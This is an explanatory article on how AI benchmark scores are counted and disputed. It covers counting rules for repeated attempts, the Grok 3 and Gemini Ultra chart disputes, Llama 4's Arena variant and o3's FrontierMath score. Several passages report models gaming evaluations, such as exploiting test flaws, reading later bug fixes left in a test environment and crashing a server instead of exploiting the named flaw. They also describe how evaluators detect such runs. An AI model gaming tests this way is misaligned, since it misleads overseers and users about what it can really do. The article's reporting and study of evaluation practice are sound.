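# Disputes over how AI benchmark and safety results are counted and reported

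## How an AI test result is made and where conventions enter

METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, produced two estimates from the same test runs of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. When it counted runs in which the model cheated as failures, it estimated that the model succeeds half the time on software tasks that take a person about 11 hours. When it counted those runs as successes, the estimate rose to more than 270 hours.

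Testing an AI system produces records of what the system did, and people then turn those records into a score. At several points in this process, testers have to choose between reasonable rules, called measurement conventions. Two testers who choose different conventions can publish different scores for the same system and both be correct.

Most published scores come from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. GPQA-Diamond, for example, has 198 multiple-choice science questions. SWE-bench Verified has 500 reports of real bugs in Python software, and a model passes a task if its repair makes the failing tests pass without breaking anything that worked before. Benchmarks have steered AI research for decades. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) traces the deep-learning boom to a 2012 result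 on the ImageNet benchmark, where a neural network beat rival methods at classifying images.

### Who reports results

The most quoted scores are the ones developers report for their own models, usually in a system card, the document released with a model to report its test results and safety assessment. Developers also use these results to make decisions about release and safeguards. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, an essay by the person who wrote OpenAI's critique of SWE-bench Verified, points out that the results serve as advertising too.

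Benchmark owners run leaderboards, which rank the systems that others submit. Some also publish run records so that outsiders can check them. Independent evaluators test models after release, or shortly before it by agreement with the developer. Epoch AI, a research group, collects scores so that researchers, practitioners and policymakers can follow the state of the art. METR uses its tests to judge whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe.

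Governments also test AI models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has examined leading models since November 2023 in areas relevant to national security and public safety, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* presents the trends for governments, industry and the public. AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tests models and drafts guidance on testing. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* lists procurement specialists and business decision-makers among the readers of test results.

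These readers want different things from a number, and that matters for how testers should produce it. A guide for outside testers from a network of ten governments and government bodies, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), tells them to fix the purpose first, because it shapes every later choice, including how they score and report. (The guide calls a single benchmark an "evaluation", a word that others keep for the whole testing exercise.)

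### From a model to a number

A tester begins by choosing a model, and a product name may cover more than one. OpenAI gave METR both the final GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version. The tester then sets how much the model may reason before it answers, how random its wording is (the "temperature"), and whether its safeguards are on. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compared four public code libraries that run GPQA-Diamond and found default temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1, along with different instructions to the model. When Epoch AI varied prompts and temperatures on one open model, the model's average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. That spread was within chance for a test with only 198 questions, and repeated runs with identical settings varied about as much.

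For models whose weights anyone can download, the tester also chooses which company's servers run the model, and this can affect the score far more than the prompt does. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that, in Epoch AI's data, the model GLM-4.6 scored around 80% on GPQA-Diamond through some providers and below 40% through others.

The harness, also called a scaffold, is the software that gives a model prompts, tools, and time and token limits (tokens are the chunks of text that a model reads and writes). Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the agent harness, which lets the model act, from the evaluation harness, which hands out tasks and records and grades the results. When a model works as an agent, taking many steps with tools, the score measures the model and its agent harness together. A tester can run every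 model in the same plain harness, which makes the comparison cleaner, or run each in the best product available for it, which comes closer to showing what the model can do. Epoch AI regards both approaches as legitimate for different purposes, and considers the harness the most influential choice in setting up a benchmark.

Results reported under the same benchmark name may cover different sets of tasks. From o3-mini onwards, OpenAI reported SWE-bench Verified on 477 of the 500 tasks because it had trouble running the rest. Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and all 500 for Claude 4. The effect on the score is small but can exceed the gap between two leading models. A system that solves 334 of 477 tasks scores 70%, but on all 500 it would score between 66.8% and 71.4%, depending on how many of the other 23 it solved. Evaluators may also run the same tasks under different rules. CAISI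 had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access, and learned from transcripts posted by other evaluators that they ran it without. The benchmark's documentation gave no clear preferred setting.

An attempt is one independent run of a system on one task (Anthropic calls it a "trial"). The same model can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so testers often make several attempts and average them. On SWE-bench Verified, Anthropic averaged 5 attempts per task for Claude Opus 4.5, 25 for Opus 4.6 and 5 again for Opus 4.7. Averaging over more attempts makes a score more stable, whereas counting a task as solved if any one of several attempts succeeds changes what the score measures and can raise it a great deal.

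Automatic tests then grade code, and a second AI model often grades answers to open questions. Graders can reject valid solutions or accept cheating. Claude Opus 4.5 once found a loophole in an airline's booking policy that got the simulated customer a better result than the test's designers had foreseen, and the grader marked it as a failure. Cheating means raising a test score by exploiting flaws in the test or using forbidden strategies instead of solving the task as intended. Hamin and Edelman searched CAISI's old transcripts and found lower bounds of 0.1% to 4.8% for the share of runs that succeeded by cheating, depending on the benchmark and the kind of cheating.

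Evaluators differ in how they score runs that succeed by cheating. METR's standard rule is to mark them as failures. CAISI suggests discarding them when they are rare and automatically failing them when they are common. On a benchmark where 0.3% of runs succeed by cheating, discarding them gives almost the same score as failing them. Both treatments require evaluators to detect the cheating first. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the institute reviews transcripts by hand for every capability result it publishes, and its automated monitor may still miss cases.

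Some attempts fail for reasons unrelated to the model, such as a server crash or a connection timeout. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* measured the effect on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of technical tasks that a model carries out on a computer. With the recommended memory and processor allowance as a hard limit, 5.8% of tasks ended in an infrastructure error. With no limit, 0.5% did, and the score was 6 percentage points higher with the same model, harness and tasks. Only part of that gain came from preventing errors. Tripling the allowance cut the error rate to 2.1% but left the score about the same, because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, the extra memory let the model use methods that had not been possible before, which made the test easier.

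A tester can count a faulty run as a failure, drop it, or run it again. Epoch AI has used two of these rules. When it compared the companies that serve open models, it retried failed calls up to three times and then scored them as wrong answers, since reliability was part of what it wanted to know. For its public table of model scores it clears the errors before it reports anything, except in extreme cases. (Some of GLM-4.6's very low scores reflect the first rule.)

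Testers then combine the grades, usually by taking a plain average, though someone assessing risk may care more about the worst case. They should also give a confidence interval, a range that expresses the statistical uncertainty of an estimate. Its width depends on what is being estimated. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from NIST, the US standards institute that houses CAISI, separates a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on all questions of that kind. The second estimate needs a wider interval because the benchmark is only a sample. A difference between two models can therefore be statistically reliable for the benchmark but not for all questions of that kind.

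The last step is to compare the result with that of a rival, an older model or a human, or with a safety limit. This comparison depends on every earlier choice and involves new ones. METR compares models with the time that people need for the same tasks. In a January note on the limits of this method, METR (2026) estimated that different conventions for those human times could shift its results by a factor of more than 1.25. Conventions can also change rankings. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) used the same data to rank a group of models under two defensible rules. Three models changed places, including one that moved from sixth to fourth.

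### An invented example

Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks and a system makes one attempt at each. It solves 60 properly and fails 20. It solves another 10 in a way the rules forbid, and loses the last 10 to infrastructure faults. Its score depends on how the tester counts the last two groups.

| | Faulty runs count as failures | Faulty runs drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden solutions count as failures | 60 of 100 = 60% | 60 of 90 = 67% |
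| Forbidden solutions drop out | 60 of 90 = 67% | 60 of 80 = 75% |
| Forbidden solutions count as successes | 70 of 100 = 70% | 70 of 90 = 78% |

The strictest rule gives 60% and the most lenient gives 78%. A rival that solved 65 of the same tasks and failed 35, with no cheating and no faults, scores 65% under every rule. It is ahead in the top left cell and behind in the other five, so one lenient choice is enough to reverse the order.

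Some cells are easier to defend than others. Dropping the faulty runs means assuming that they would have succeeded as often as the rest, and Anthropic's experience with Terminal-Bench suggests that this can be too generous. Rerunning the ten tasks would replace the assumption with data. If forbidden solutions count as failures, the score after the reruns must fall between 60% and 70%, so either system could still lead.

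Confidence intervals do not account for the choice of counting rule, because each is calculated under one rule. The usual formula gives a 95% interval of about 50% to 70% for the strict score and 69% to 86% for the lenient one, so the two barely overlap even though they describe the same runs. A five-point lead on 100 tasks could be due to chance in any case. Anthropic similarly notes that differences in computing resources can affect scores on top of the statistical uncertainty. It advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 percentage points on agent benchmarks until the testers have documented and matched their set-ups.

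### Conventions, errors and fraud

A dispute is about conventions when each figure is correct under a stated rule and a reasonable person could choose either, though one may suit the test's purpose better. On CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, CAISI found that some models crashed the target server with a flood of traffic or a similar attack instead of exploiting the vulnerability named in the task. Someone measuring skill at exploiting vulnerabilities should count that as a failure, but a server owner who wants to know whether an AI agent could take the server offline has good reason to count it as a success.

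An error differs from a convention because nobody defends the figure once the mistake is known. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes an error in the statistical model behind METR's own estimates. Correcting it lowered the results for recent models by up to 20%. The Decoder reports another error, which involved a small coding model called IQuest-Coder that had beaten much larger rivals on SWE-bench. A developer noticed that the test environment contained the full history of each software project, including the later repairs, and the model had looked up the answers there. Leaving the repairs in the environment was an error, but whether to fail those runs or discard them is a question of convention.

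Fraud requires an intent to deceive. If the tester in the invented example published 78% and falsely stated that forbidden solutions had counted as failures, that would be fraud. Trying all six rules and publishing only the most flattering result is harder to classify, since the published figure is correct under its rule. The International Network recommends preregistration, in which testers settle their method before they collect data, and this would prevent most of this selective reporting. Some evidence suggests that outright inflation is uncommon. Epoch AI compared developers' own GPQA scores for models released between 2023 and 2025 with its independent runs and found that most agreed closely. GPQA is a simple test, however, so the finding may not carry over to agent benchmarks.

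People can also agree on a score but disagree about what the test is good for. OpenAI, for example, concluded that SWE-bench Verified no longer gave a meaningful signal of software development ability. A developer who still reports a result on it may have counted every run correctly, so recounting the runs would not settle the disagreement.

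## How many attempts count: Grok 3 and the AIME mathematics test

In February 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, launched its Grok 3 models with a bar chart of scores on that year's American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a 30-question contest for strong high-school students. Grok 3 had the highest score, 93.3%. The launch post, *Grok 3 Beta* (2025), labelled this score "cons@64", which means that the model answered each question 64 times and its most common answer counted as its final one.

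Esade's *Which is the best AI* describes the chart's Grok bars as having a dark part for a single answer and a lighter part on top for the 64-answer vote. No other company's model had a lighter part, so OpenAI's o3-mini, set to high reasoning effort, appeared with only its single-attempt score. That score came from *MathArena* (2025), an independent project that runs models on new mathematics contests and averages four attempts per question. Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* gives xAI's figures for both the single answer and the 64-answer vote.

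| Model | One attempt | Most common of 64 answers |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high) | 86.7% | missing from the chart |
| Grok 3 mini | 82% | 90.8% |
| o1 (medium) | 81.7% | missing from the chart |
| Grok 3 | 77.3% | 93.3% |

With one attempt, Grok 3 scores lowest of the four, just under three questions out of 30 behind o3-mini-high. With the vote, it gets 28 questions right, the highest score in the table, but neither OpenAI model has a voting score for comparison.

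Users of X noticed within a day. One wrote on 18 February that, without the lighter part, Grok 3 was roughly an "o1 level model", which would put xAI about nine months behind OpenAI. Two days later Boris Power, who worked on applied research at OpenAI, wrote that the Grok team had incentives to "cheat and deceive in evals" and that o3-mini was better in every evaluation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, called this completely wrong: "We just used the same method you guys used." LatestLY's *Grok 3 Benchmarks Misleading* (2025) reproduces the posts.

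Babuschkin was right that OpenAI had drawn its charts the same way. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI's launch post for o1, used solid bars for the score from one attempt and shading for the score from a 64-sample vote, and OpenAI (2025) used the shading again when it launched o3-mini, three weeks before Grok 3. But OpenAI was comparing its own models, while xAI compared its model with other companies' and showed the vote score only for its own. The o1 post gave both AIME scores for every model. In the o3-mini chart, as Data Phoenix points out, the vote raised the older o1's score, and o3-mini-high still beat it with one attempt.

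Power's claim that o3-mini beat Grok 3 on "every eval" was also too broad. According to *Grok 3 Scales Up*, Grok 3 mini in its usual mode beat o3-mini-high on the previous year's AIME, on GPQA and on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, so the claim holds only if Grok 3 mini does not count as Grok 3.

An X user called Teortaxes thought that OpenAI's single attempt deserved more scrutiny than xAI's vote. The point has merit because the amount of computation in an attempt can vary. In MathArena's tests, o3-mini scored 48.3% on the 2025 AIME at low effort, 76.7% at medium and 86.7% at high, all under the one-attempt rule. Running it at high effort cost an average of $1.92 per contest, compared with $0.32 for Grok 3 mini at its own high setting. A rule that equalised spending instead of attempts would have been more favourable to Grok 3 mini.

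Nobody ever settled the dispute. Neither side withdrew anything, and in July 2026 xAI's post still gave 93.3% with the same label. The published scores do not allow a like-for-like ranking with voting. o3-mini-high averaged 26 questions at one attempt and would have needed 28 to draw level. That is plausible, since voting had raised o1 from 74.4% to 83.3% on the 2024 exam, but it is a guess. The single-attempt ranking is on firmer ground, although it rests on xAI's own figure for the full Grok 3. MathArena's AIME results leave that model out, and Artificial Analysis' *Grok 3 Reasoning Beta*, an independent tester's page for it, has no scores. (MathArena did test Grok 3 mini and got 81.7%, almost exactly what xAI had reported.)

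Two months after the dispute, OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4-mini* reported that o4-mini, using a Python tool, scored 99.5% with one attempt and 100% when the most common of eight answers was counted. Scores were now so close to the maximum that the choice of counting rule stopped mattering on this test.

### Six ways to combine attempts

The simplest score is pass@1, the chance that a model succeeds in a single attempt. If a tester runs the model n times on a task and c runs succeed, the estimate for that task is c/n, and the tester averages these estimates over all the tasks. Averaging over several attempts gives a steadier estimate of pass@1, so Vals AI, another independent tester, ran each model eight times on the AIME. Pass@1 is a suitable measure for someone who asks a question once and uses whatever answer comes back.

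The score called pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It fits someone who can recognise a right answer cheaply, such as a programmer with a good set of tests. It also fits an attacker, who can fail many times and needs to get through once. The usual way to estimate it comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's Codex. (Babuschkin, then at OpenAI, was a co-author.) The direct method is to make k attempts per task and check whether any passed, but the result jumps around a lot. Chen and colleagues instead made more attempts than they needed, n = 200 for k up to 100, and calculated for each task

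pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain only failures, so subtracting it from 1 leaves the share with at least one success. With four attempts, one of them successful, there are six possible pairs and three contain only failures. Pass@2 is therefore 50%.

Estimating pass@k directly from the observed success rate, as 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, is biased, as Chen and colleagues showed. In the small example, this shortcut gives 1 − 0.75² = 44%, which is too low. More attempts shrink the bias. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has an example with 50 successes in 200 attempts and puts pass@10 at about 0.94, which matches the shortcut's result, while the proper formula gives 0.948.

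The formula also needs the attempts to be independent. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) objects to people who plug in the number of test cases that one program passed, as if each test case were a separate attempt. Temperature also affects the score, because a higher temperature produces more varied attempts, which are more likely to include a success. For one small model, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, so a tester who picks the best temperature for one score understates the other.

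Most users cannot recognise the right answer among a hundred. Best-of-k with a selector fits their case, because the model makes k attempts, another procedure picks one, and only that one counts. The resulting score can be far lower than pass@k. The best Codex model solved 37.7% of its programming problems with one sample, and 44.5% when the researchers picked, out of 100 samples, the one to which the model itself gave the highest average probability. At least one of the 100 samples was right for 77.5% of the problems. Without the test answers, users could not have obtained most of the apparent gain from 100 attempts.

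A better method of choosing among a model's sampled answers raises its score. OpenAI reported three valid scores for o1 on the 2024 AIME: 74% with one sample, 83% with a vote among 64 samples, and 93% when a trained scoring function ranked 1,000 samples.

Cons@k takes a vote among k attempts and selects the most common answer, which requires no training and no answer key. It suits questions with short, definite answers, because the tester has to be able to tell when two answers match. It resembles a product that runs the model many times in the background and shows the user only the winning answer. People often confuse cons@k with pass@k. The X user who called Grok 3 an o1-level model described the lighter bars as "best of N", and Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024) includes a correction for using "pass@" to refer to voting.

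Finally, pass^k is the chance that all k attempts succeed. The same counting argument gives the estimate C(c, k) / C(n, k). This measure suits agents doing work where every failure matters, such as handling refunds all day.

### The same two models under each rule

On a hypothetical benchmark of ten tasks, Model A always solves the same six and never solves the other four, while Model B solves each task half the time.

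| Rule | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1, or the average over any number of attempts | 60% | 50% |
| pass@2 | 60% | 75% |
| pass@10 | 60% | 99.9% |
| pass^2 | 60% | 25% |
| pass^10 | 60% | 0.1% |
| cons@k, with many attempts | 60% | anywhere from 50% to nearly 100% |

Model A scores higher than model B when each gets one attempt. If one success in several attempts is enough, B overtakes A with two attempts and solves nearly every problem by ten. If every attempt must succeed, A is ahead again and B scores close to zero. A's score stays the same throughout because it behaves the same way on each attempt.

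The last row depends on whether B repeats the same wrong answer, which doesn't matter under the other rules. If B's wrong answers are all different, the right answer easily wins the vote on every task and B's score approaches 100%. If B makes the same mistake every time it fails, the right and wrong answers tie, and its score stays at about 50%.

Voting can also lower a score. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time and gives one particular wrong answer 45% of the time. A single attempt scores 40% on average, but with enough attempts the wrong answer wins nearly every vote and the score on that question falls towards zero. Voting pushes the score on each question towards 0% or 100%, so the total rises only if the right answer is the model's most common answer on enough questions, which it usually is. On the biology questions in GPQA-Diamond, though, o1 scored 69.2% with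 one attempt and 68.4% with a vote among 64. The drop is tiny and may be due to chance, but o1's predecessor, o1-preview, had gained almost eight points from voting on the same questions.

### Gemini Ultra and GPT-4 in December 2023

Google faced a similar dispute more than a year before Grok 3. It announced Gemini Ultra as the first model to beat human experts on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. The expert score was 89.8%, and Google's technical report, *Gemini* (2023), lists 90.04% for Ultra and 87.29% for OpenAI's GPT-4.

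Both figures used a more elaborate rule than a plain vote. The model answered each question 32 times, writing out its reasoning each time. If enough of the answers agreed, the most common one counted. Otherwise, the tester discarded them and used the model's single most likely answer, given without reasoning. Most earlier MMLU scores came from a simpler set-up called 5-shot, in which the prompt contains five solved examples and the model answers once.

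| Rule | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5-shot, one answer | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| Plain vote among 32 reasoned answers | 85.0% | about 87.3% |
| Vote, with a fallback when answers disagree | 90.0% | 87.3% |

Ultra leads under only one of the three methods, which is also the only one under which it beats the experts. Compared with a plain vote, the fallback raised Ultra's score by five points but did not improve GPT-4's. Presumably, on questions where Ultra's answers varied widely, it was less accurate when it reasoned than when it answered immediately.

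Google did better than xAI in one respect. It also tested GPT-4 with its own 32-sample procedure and printed the 5-shot scores in the same table, so a careful reader could see that the ranking reversed. But the headline claim, "first to beat human experts," was misleading because it was true of Gemini Ultra with the 32-sample procedure, which someone who asked it a question once was not using.

### Parallel modes in the launch tables of 2026

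Companies have since begun to sell repeated attempts as a product. In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4 with a "Heavy" version that ran several agents at once. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, Scientific American reported 25.4% for Grok 4 alone, 38.6% with tools and 44.4% for Heavy. Most of Heavy's gain over Grok 4 alone came from the tools, and the extra agents added about six points. A Heavy subscription cost $300 a month, ten times the price of the regular version.

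OpenAI's counterpart is the "ultra" setting of GPT-5.6, which coordinates four agents by default. The launch table in OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) has a separate column for it, "GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra", next to the one for GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 88.8% | 91.9% |
| BrowseComp (finding information on the web) | 90.4% | 92.2% |
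| SEC-Bench Pro (demonstrating security flaws) | 71.2% | 74.3% |

This is much clearer than two shades on a bar, and the chart in R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026) keeps the distinction by marking the 91.9 as "multi-agent". The agents also work together and return one result, so 91.9% is a pass@1 score for a larger and more expensive system, which customers can buy. Grok 3's launch post described a "Think" button for users but no mode that took 64 attempts and voted, which makes the 93.3% harder to defend as a measure of what users would get.

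In the text of the same announcement, OpenAI credits "GPT-5.6 Sol" with a record 92.2% on BrowseComp, but the table lists that score under Sol Ultra. The error does not change the winner, since plain Sol's 90.4% also beats the best rival's 88%.

On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the choice of column matters more. The best rival score in OpenAI's table is again 88%, so plain Sol leads by 0.8 points, within the 3-point margin that Anthropic advises readers to distrust. Sol Ultra leads by 3.9 points, which looks like a real advantage, but Sol Ultra uses four agents and its competitors' scores are not labeled that way. Independent testing does not help much, because Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) has no score corresponding to Sol Ultra's 91.9%. It lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 85.77% in a common harness, and its top score for any model is 87.64%.

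A fair table would also show the resources that the extra attempts use. OpenAI's charts partly do this by comparing ultra with a one-agent baseline and including all the agents in the token and price totals. They show only the lead agent's time, which is reasonable because that is how long the user waits.

xAI, for its part, has changed how it treats competitors. Onyx Digital Intelligence (2026), in *The table was honest*, a blog post about the launch of Grok 4.6 that August, found a table of ten benchmarks in which seven of the best scores, in bold, belonged to rivals. A footnote explained that xAI had used the best self-reported or public result for each of them. That rule would have prevented the complaint of 2025 if anyone had published a 64-answer vote for o3-mini-high. It does not equalise attempts, however, and a rival's best public result may well come from a parallel mode.

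## Which version of a model is scored: Llama 4, o3 and systems with fallbacks

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model whose weights anyone can download, and advertised a score of 1417 on the LMArena leaderboard, enough for second place. Meta had entered a different version from the one it released. The released version ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it.

LMArena, now called Arena, ranks models by users' votes. A user types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model turns the votes into scores. A 100-point lead over another model means winning about 64% of match-ups against it.

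Meta had partly disclosed the switch. In its launch text, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, it credited Maverick with "a best-in-class performance to cost ratio with an experimental chat version" that scored 1417. That sentence pairs the cost of one version with the score of another. The leaderboard entry also had "Experimental" in its name, and LMArena had no specific rule against customised versions, as Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out. But readers were not told that the result did not apply to the free model. Meta said that it experiments with all kinds of versions and that this one was optimised for chat.

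LMArena published more than 2,000 of the match-ups. The experimental version wrote long, heavily formatted answers full of emoticons in them, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*. LMArena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to please human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena added the downloadable version to the leaderboard and promised to tighten its rules.

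In January 2026 Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit". He said the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results" (quoted in Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*). If he is right, the problem affected more than one leaderboard, and no single version of Llama 4 earned all the scores that Meta published, though each score could still be correct for the version that earned it.

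### Choosing the best of several private variants

Three weeks after the Llama 4 launch, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, argued that LMArena's rules had made such selection easy. They combined records of 2 million match-ups, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. They also collected 5,800 match-ups from early 2025 to trace unnamed test models to their developers. Meta had tested 27 private variants in the month before the Llama 4 release, plus 16 on a separate leaderboard for vision. Google had tested 10. A developer could see all its scores and publish only the variant it liked best. (Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which enters its own models in the Arena, and the paper says so.)

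Choosing the best score raises a developer's result on average, even when all the variants are equally good. Suppose two variants both have a true score of 1200, and luck in the voting gives each either 1190 or 1210 with equal probability. The chance that at least one gets 1210 is three in four, so the better score averages 0.75 × 1210 + 0.25 × 1190 = 1205, five points above the true score.

If N variants are equally good and the luck in their scores follows a bell curve, picking the highest score adds, on average, the standard error of one score (the typical size of the luck) times a factor that grows slowly with N.

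| Variants tested | Factor | Gain if the standard error is 11 points | Gain if it is 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 8 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 10 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 11 |

The 11-point column is consistent with an experiment in the paper. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a small Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1069 and 1052, each plus or minus about 21 points. Four other models ranked between the two copies. They also entered two different variants of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between.

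The paper also simulated the effect, but its figures are inconsistent. A summary gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, while the main text gives about 50 points from 20. Under the formula above, the first gain requires a spread of 65 points between variants and the second a spread of 27. Both spreads are much larger than the chance variation in the Aya scores, so the variants must also differ in quality to produce such gains.

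LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* said that the researchers had chosen the simulation's spread arbitrarily. LMArena's own estimate was a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, which matches the last column of the table. It also argued, correctly, that the advantage fades because the winning variant keeps collecting votes after release. If a variant has 20 points of luck after 3,000 test votes, 3,000 votes after release cut the advantage to about 10 points on average, and 27,000 cut it to 2. However, the early score has already been quoted in the launch announcement by then.

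Gains from real differences between variants last. LMArena regards them as a benefit, since a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. That defence works only if the developer releases the winning model, which Meta did not do. Willison also objected that letting companies enter dozens of models and quietly withdraw the losers encourages them to game the site, and that the hidden scores would have shown how consistently each company builds good models.

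The two sides also disagreed about whether private testing was fair. Singh and colleagues described it as an unstated privilege for a few companies, and found no academic lab using it. LMArena replied that it had published its policy in March 2024, that any developer could test as many variants as its capacity allowed, and that Cohere itself had tested nine models before release in 2025. Private testing also gives developers user prompts they can train on. In the paper's experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% increased its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objected that ArenaHard uses a fixed set of 500 prompts and has an AI model grade the answers, so the result may not carry over to human voters.

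The table assumes that each variant's luck is independent, which is reasonable when every variant faces different voters. On a benchmark with fixed questions, related variants tend to get the same ones right, so testing extra variants helps less. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculated that 27 related variants need the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how alike they are. They also examined 394 pairs of neighbouring models on another site, the Open LLM Leaderboard, and found that in 391 pairs the higher-ranked model's lead lacked statistical support even before any correction for hidden selection.

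Arena has since closed the loophole that Meta used. The April 2026 rules in its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* require a developer that wants a launch-day score for a model still in early release to confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release. Arena removes the model if the two differ. Scores from anonymous testing are preliminary until Arena collects enough new votes. Developers may still test several variants, and Arena shares those results with them privately. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and suggested a limit of three variants at a time.

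### o3 on FrontierMath

The version of OpenAI's o3 that got the headline score was not available to customers. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3 had solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of original mathematics problems that typically take a specialist hours. In April 2025 Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released and got about 10%.

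| | OpenAI's figure | Epoch AI's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Score | over 25% | about 10% |
| Model | prerelease o3 | released o3 |
| Computation | "aggressive test-time compute settings" | a smaller, released setting |
| Problems | probably an earlier set of 180 | a later set of 290 |
| Harness | OpenAI's own | Epoch AI's own |

Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*, attributes the phrase about computation to Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested the prerelease o3 on its own reasoning puzzles, confirmed that the public o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and products, and that every released setting used less computation than the version it had tested. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that the difference in scores may also come from different problem sets and a possibly stronger harness at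 OpenAI.

The change of problems is unlikely to explain the whole gap, so the model, its computation or its harness probably accounts for at least part of it. A system that solves 25% of 180 problems gets 45 right. If the later set contained all 180 and the system failed all 110 added problems, it would still score 45 out of 290, or 15.5%. Nobody can divide the gap more precisely without running the December system on the later set.

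BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* notes that OpenAI's December results also included a lower bound that matched Epoch AI's figure. OpenAI had therefore published a score close to what customers would get, but it led its announcement with the higher number. OpenAI also paid for FrontierMath's development and has exclusive access to part of it, which gave outsiders another reason to want an independent run.

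In June 2026 Epoch AI addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems, correcting 135 and removing 12, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Both o3 scores therefore come from a version with many faulty problems and can be compared only approximately with later scores. FrontierMath has also since become too easy to separate the leading models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the main set and 88% on Tier 4, the hardest group, that same month, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

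In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved the last remaining Tier 4 problem and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, according to 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). Every problem has now been solved at least once by some AI system, which is a more lenient measure than any one model's score. Epoch AI's follow-up test consists of 68 Erdős problems that were unsolved in August 2026. Burnham explains in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* that every system gets a fixed budget, so a developer cannot raise its score with "aggressive" settings.

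### Claude Fable 5 and its fallback

The version of Claude Fable 5 on the leaderboard included a second model, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic did not release to the public, but adds classifiers, programs that screen each prompt for risky subjects such as cybersecurity and biology. If a classifier flags a prompt, Opus 4.8 can answer it instead. This fallback is automatic in Anthropic's own apps, but developers who use the API get a refusal unless they switch it on.

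Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5 with the fallback enabled and ranked it first on its Intelligence Index, a composite of ten tests. Fable 5 scored 64.9, about 5 points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and used the fallback on about 8% of tasks. Clément Delangue, who heads the open-model host Hugging Face, objected that the leaderboard compared single models with a service that falls back on a second model. The reply was that the leaderboard measures services.

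The choice could plausibly have decided first place. If the tasks with fallback were solved about as often as the rest, counting them all as failures would lower Fable 5's score by roughly 5 points, which is about the size of its lead. This estimate is rough because not all ten tests are scored as a simple share of tasks solved. Artificial Analysis named the fallback model in its description of the entry and kept the same rule when it tested Fable 5.1 in September.

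Vals AI published scores under both rules. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports the figures for Fable 5, and Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports those for its successor.

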